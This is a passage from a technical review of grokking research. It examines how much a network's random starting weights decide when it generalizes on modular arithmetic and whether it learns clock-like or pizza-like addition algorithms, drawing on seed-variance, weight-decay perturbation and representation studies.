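| 1,000 and 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.04 | 100% |

The seeds have exactly the same effect in all three cases. The 1–2% figure is useful for predicting grokking times across very different settings, but it doesn't help explain why two runs in one setting differ, because their hyperparameters are the same.

The reruns of single settings with five seeds each address that question more directly, and their median spread is 8%. The reported maximum of 18% is doubtful, because the paper attributes it to a setting at the edge of the grokking region that isn't in its table of the ten settings, and the table shows a spread of 68% for a fast setting. In that fast setting, four of the five seeds grokked, in 350 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 238 steps. In another fast setting, all five seeds are listed as grokking at 300 steps. The times appear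 to come from checks every 100 steps, so small percentages in fast settings mean little.

Even the 8% may not be entirely due to starting weights. The paper describes the five runs both as different seeds and as different initializations, so the training pairs may have changed too. The fitted formula also covers only the 297 runs that grokked, not the 59 that didn't within 150,000 steps, so it leaves out any influence of the starting weights on whether a network groks at all.

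### Studies that find larger differences

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider spread for a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. Across five seeds, grokking times ranged from 9,200 to 26,500 steps, a factor of 2.9. In a separate set of ten seeds, the mean grokking time was 14,360 steps, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 28% of the mean.

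*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports that the delay between memorizing and generalizing varies by about 20% between seeds. This isn't directly comparable to a variation in the total time. The paper gives a formula that predicts the delay from the learning rate, the weight decay and the size of the weights at memorization. On 26 runs not used for fitting, its predictions were off by 17.7% on average, while the delays themselves differed by a factor of up to 41. The formula predicts differences between settings well, but its errors are about as large as the spread between seeds.

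Differences between the studies could explain why the transformers varied more than the perceptrons. The entropy study trained on a smaller share of the pairs than any setting in the perceptron study, so its networks may have been closer to the boundary where grokking fails. It also used batches of 512 from a training set of 1,881 pairs, so batch order was probably another source of variation. In LeDoux's experiments, changing only the batch order changed when networks grokked. Truong and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to different random initializations, but they report no experiment that varies only the initialization.

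### When the outcome becomes fixed

Another way to measure the influence of the starting weights is to copy a network at some step and train each copy with different noise from then on. If copies made at step 1,000 all end up alike, the outcome was settled by then. If copies made at step 0 differ as much as networks with unrelated starting weights, the starting weights had little influence.

Work on other tasks suggests that much of the outcome becomes fixed early, but after training has begun. The evidence, described earlier, comes from the straight-line test that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues applied to copies trained with different data orders, and from Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues' work on tiny disturbances.

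Two solutions are connected if the loss doesn't rise along the straight line between their weights. Lin and Wang define the barrier as the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds an even change from one end's loss to the other's. If the ends have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, an even change would give 0.15 halfway. If the actual loss there is 0.95, and the excess is no larger anywhere else, the barrier is 0.80. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks solve the task in much the same way.

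Lin and Wang used this measure on grokking networks, but they changed weight decay instead of noise. They copied each network at many points on the plateau, along with the state of its optimizer and random-number generator. They raised or lowered each copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it. The largest change was 5% of the normal weight decay in the even-or-odd task, 17% in sparse parity and 12.5% in modular addition. The experiment covered 70 original runs and 239,260 copies.

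Early in the plateau, these brief changes shifted the time of generalization in no consistent direction. A small increase in weight decay could speed up one copy while a larger increase slowed another. Later, more weight decay made generalization come earlier and less weight decay made it come later, roughly in proportion to the change. In one run on the even-or-odd task, the network had fitted its training set by epoch 375, this pattern appeared between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, and test accuracy reached 95% around epoch 9,600.

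Copies changed early also often ended in solutions separated from the original by a high barrier, while those changed late ended in connected ones. After the middle of the plateau, a brief change in weight decay could still affect when a network generalized, but had much less effect on which solution it reached.

These results make it unlikely that the starting weights robustly fix the timing on the even-or-odd task. Each step used the whole training set, so the starting weights and the data determined the entire run, apart from rounding. Yet a small push thousands of epochs after the start could change the result unpredictably. Predicting the timing from the starting weights would therefore require very precise knowledge of them and of everything that happened afterwards.

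The runs on the even-or-odd task and on sparse parity aren't typical, because Lin and Wang selected them for having a long plateau and a single sharp rise. Only 105 of the 1,000 even-or-odd runs and 24 of the 508 parity runs met these criteria. They used all 16 modular addition runs, which showed the same general pattern.

A network whose response has become orderly may also fail to generalize if training then changes. In Truong and colleagues' delay experiments, all three ordinary runs grokked, but none of the six runs in which the researchers held the weight norm fixed or removed weight decay after memorization did. An outcome can be settled only if training continues as before.

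No grokking study appears to have copied a partly trained network and varied only the noise in the rest of training. Ootani's comparison of one thread with four is close, but the thread counts differ from the first step. Starting each seed on one thread and switching to four at different epochs would show how late the switch can still change whether the network groks. If switching stopped changing the outcome before the network had memorized its training set, the long plateau that follows would have little influence on whether it groks.

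In Lin and Wang's modular addition networks, the barriers were already low well before the timing responses became orderly. The networks therefore seem to have settled on a solution while a small change in weight decay could still shift the time of generalization unpredictably. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the competition between frequencies was mostly over by the end of memorization. Neither experiment shows how much the starting weights determined which solution emerged.

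## Do the starting weights choose the algorithm or only its details?

Whether the starting weights determine a network's solution depends partly on what counts as a different solution. Two networks that both add correctly may use different algorithms, or they may use the same algorithm with different neurons.

### Four levels of difference

Nanda and colleagues' comparison of seeds included one transformer with frequencies 40, 44 and 53 and another with frequencies 17, 32, 42 and 51. One can compare this pair at four levels:

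- **Family of algorithm.** According to Nanda and colleagues, both networks add by rotating around circles, so they are the same at this level.
- **Frequencies.** The networks have none in common. Multiplying every number by a constant can turn one frequency into another, but it can't turn three frequencies into four, so this is more than a difference in labels.
- **Neurons.** Most neurons in such networks carry a single frequency. A neuron that carries frequency 44 in one network has no counterpart in the other. Even two networks that both used 40, 44 and 53 could assign them to different neurons.
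- **Exact weights.** Networks that match in every other respect can still have different weights. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any answer.

Tiny changes to the starting weights can change the exact weights a network ends up with. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes modular addition networks trained with a method meant to produce separate modules. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights led to quite different connections between the second layer and the output, although most modules stayed in the same positions. It would be practically impossible to predict such differences from any simple property of the starting weights.

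Sager and colleagues found that the number of neurons in use varied little between seeds. The frequencies vary more, and their starting signals partly predict which ones survive. It is less clear whether the starting weights can also change the family of algorithm the network learns.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two families of networks that add correctly. A clock network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' account. This requires multiplying values derived from the two numbers. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which usually lies inside the circle, and gets the answer from the line through the centre that contains this midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

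Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 again, with the numbers at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line that runs through 231.4 and 51.4 degrees, but at different distances from the centre. A pizza gives the right answer a lower score when the midpoint is close to the centre, while a clock's score stays the same:

| Question | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
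|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A single circle in a pizza network therefore works poorly for numbers that sit almost opposite each other, so the network needs several circles to get all pairs right. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

They use this pattern to classify networks. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 when the right answer's score depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, and near 1 when the distance hardly matters. It was 0.17 for their example pizza and 0.85 for their example clock. A second measure compares how the two numbers' embeddings affect the scores. The effects were 99% similar in the pizza and 33% in the clock.

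### Attention, width and seeds

In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the pairs modulo 59. They varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. Attention normally combines this information in proportions that depend on the input, which makes multiplication possible. Each run had a random attention rate between 0, where the proportions are fixed and equal, and 1, where attention works normally.

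Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. In a second set of runs, which also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before clocks dominated. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more capable but improves attention less, because attention still supplies only single numbers as proportions. They present the results as scatter plots with fitted boundaries and don't give the percentage of networks in each family.

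The plots include only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, so clocks and pizzas aren't the only families.

But the filter may also have excluded some ordinary clocks and pizzas, because it requires the embedding's four strongest directions to be almost pure waves. If two circles are equally strong, one of these directions can mix their frequencies and fail the test. Ding and colleagues found that such directions match the circles only loosely.

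These experiments make it hard to tell how much results differ between seeds within one setting, because each run had its own attention rate. The closest evidence is a side experiment with width 1,024 and normal attention, where Zhong and colleagues obtained a clear pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156, after "several tries". Runs with the same settings apparently ended differently, but the paper doesn't report how many tries there were or what the others produced.

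None of these experiments isolates the effect of initialization. According to the abstract, small changes to settings and initializations can lead to different algorithms "from a fixed training set". But in the main experiments, the attention rate changed along with the starting weights, and in some the width did too. The training pairs were chosen at random, and it is unclear from the appendix whether all runs used the same ones. Batch order can't have affected the results, because every step used the whole training set.

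### The same method with different representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a common method across seven groups:

- addition modulo 113 and modulo 118
- the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and with 61 sides
- all rearrangements of five and of six objects
- the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

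They trained perceptrons and one-layer transformers on each group, with four seeds each, for a total of 56 networks. They also trained perceptrons on the group of rearrangements of five objects with 50 seeds, and these networks consistently grokked.

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that all these networks use the same general method. A network turns each member of the group into matrices from one or more irreducible representations, multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the product. For modular addition, this method is the clock algorithm. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Stander and colleagues, who trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions. They found circuits that sort the rearrangements into blocks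 called cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

The representations used varied between seeds. The group of rearrangements of five objects has six nontrivial irreducible representations, and most of the 50 perceptrons used two of them. These were typically the sign representation, which only records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks used more than two, drawing on another 4 × 4 representation and two 5 × 5 ones, but none used the 6 × 6 one.

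The sign representation consistently came first, but the order of the rest also varied. They didn't appear strictly in order of size, and networks with the same representations sometimes learned them in different orders.

Chughtai and colleagues describe the training data as identical across seeds. If this means that the networks trained on the same pairs, only the starting weights can explain these differences, apart from rounding, because every step used the whole training set.

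Starting size doesn't fully explain which representations a network learns. A study by He and colleagues found that larger representations won more often in a similar group, and suggested that their larger total starting size was the reason. Yet in Chughtai and colleagues' experiment, the largest representation never won. The two 4 × 4 representations should also start equally large on average, but networks used the standard one more often, even though the other performs better for the same total weight. He and colleagues trained on the complete table and counted neurons rather than networks, so both results may be right.

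### Ties and near-ties

One explanation for these results is that the architecture and training settings determine the family of algorithm, while the starting weights determine which of several equivalent versions the network learns. This is plausible for modular addition because no frequency suits the task better than another, so a small random advantage can determine which ones the network uses. But relabelling the numbers can't turn a pizza into a clock, so one family may suit an architecture better than the other. A random advantage for the less suitable family would then have to outweigh that difference.

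Several results support this view. The change from pizzas to clocks persisted when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a similar function, gave the two numbers separate embeddings or added an equals sign to the input. In a simpler network without attention, joining the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them produced very different solutions. Sager and colleagues found the same circular computation, not the pizza, under every learning rule that produced grokking.

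But the versions that different seeds produce aren't always equivalent. Networks with three frequencies and networks with four differ in more than labels, and so do networks that use different 4 × 4 representations. Some seeds may therefore lead to a less efficient version of the same method, as Varma and colleagues suspected.

The pizza at width 1,024 may be a case of seeds changing the family itself, although the different tries may also have had different training pairs. Zhong and colleagues chose this width by extrapolating from their earlier runs, in which the boundary between the families rose with width. Normal attention may therefore be close to the boundary at this width, where neither family has much of an advantage. If so, the result would fit a looser version of the tie-breaking explanation, in which seeds can change the family near the boundary but rarely do elsewhere.

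Sparse parity may be another example. Merrill and colleagues' networks seemed to end with two different designs, but the runs also differed in more than their starting weights.

The solution can also change during training. Zhong and colleagues observed a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a transformer with normal attention, but it gradually disappeared. Some of Chughtai and colleagues' smaller networks lost the sign representation after they had generalized, which made room for a larger one. The starting weights could still have determined these changes.

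### How finely to distinguish algorithms

The number of algorithms depends on how finely one distinguishes them. Researchers disagree even about whether clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues treat them as versions of one abstract algorithm, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes them as geometrically equivalent.

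The number of possible algorithms depends on which differences we count. Suppose a network learning arithmetic modulo 113 uses three of the 56 frequencies. There are 27,720 possible sets of three, but only 495 if we treat two sets as the same whenever relabelling the numbers turns one into the other. If only the family of algorithm matters, there may be just one. Two seeds would therefore almost always lead to different algorithms on the strictest count, but might always lead to the same one on the loosest.

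The boundary between clocks and pizzas is also blurry. Zhong and colleagues give a distance irrelevance of 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and 0.4 to 1 as typical of clocks, but they used 0.6 as the cutoff when fitting one of their boundaries, so a network scoring 0.5 could count as either. They also suggest some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Writing out the algorithm as a program can make the comparison explicit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), two networks share an interpretation if the same program correctly describes cause and effect inside both. Networks with two and six layers can pass this test. But for modular addition, researchers still have to decide whether the program should specify the frequencies or only the addition of angles.

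### Predicting the family and changing it

To show that the starting weights select a family, an experimenter would need to predict the family from those weights before training. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that lottery tickets in the starting weights might make it possible to predict which representations a network will learn. For clocks and pizzas, the experimenter could choose an attention rate at which both families are common, fix the training pairs, and train several hundred networks that differ only in their starting weights.

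One plausible predictor is how strongly the attention proportions depend on the input before training, since a clock needs this dependence to multiply. The experimenter could fit the prediction on half the networks and test it on the other half, where it would have to do clearly better than always guessing the more common family.

Even a successful prediction could rest on a property that is only correlated with the real cause. So the experimenter would also need to change the family by editing only the starting weights. Ding and colleagues did this for frequencies by enlarging or shrinking one frequency's starting signal. For example, the experimenter could take the starting weights of networks that became pizzas, edit them so that attention depends more strongly on the input, and retrain on the same pairs. If these networks became clocks, and the opposite edit turned clocks into pizzas,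 this would be strong evidence that the starting weights can select the family.

The edits would have to stay within the range that random draws normally produce, because a larger edit would amount to changing the initialization scale. Random edits of the same size would be an important control, because almost any disturbance near the boundary might change the family, in which case the result would not be evidence about attention in particular. Repeating the experiment with other training sets would show whether the same starting weights favour one family consistently or only with certain training pairs.
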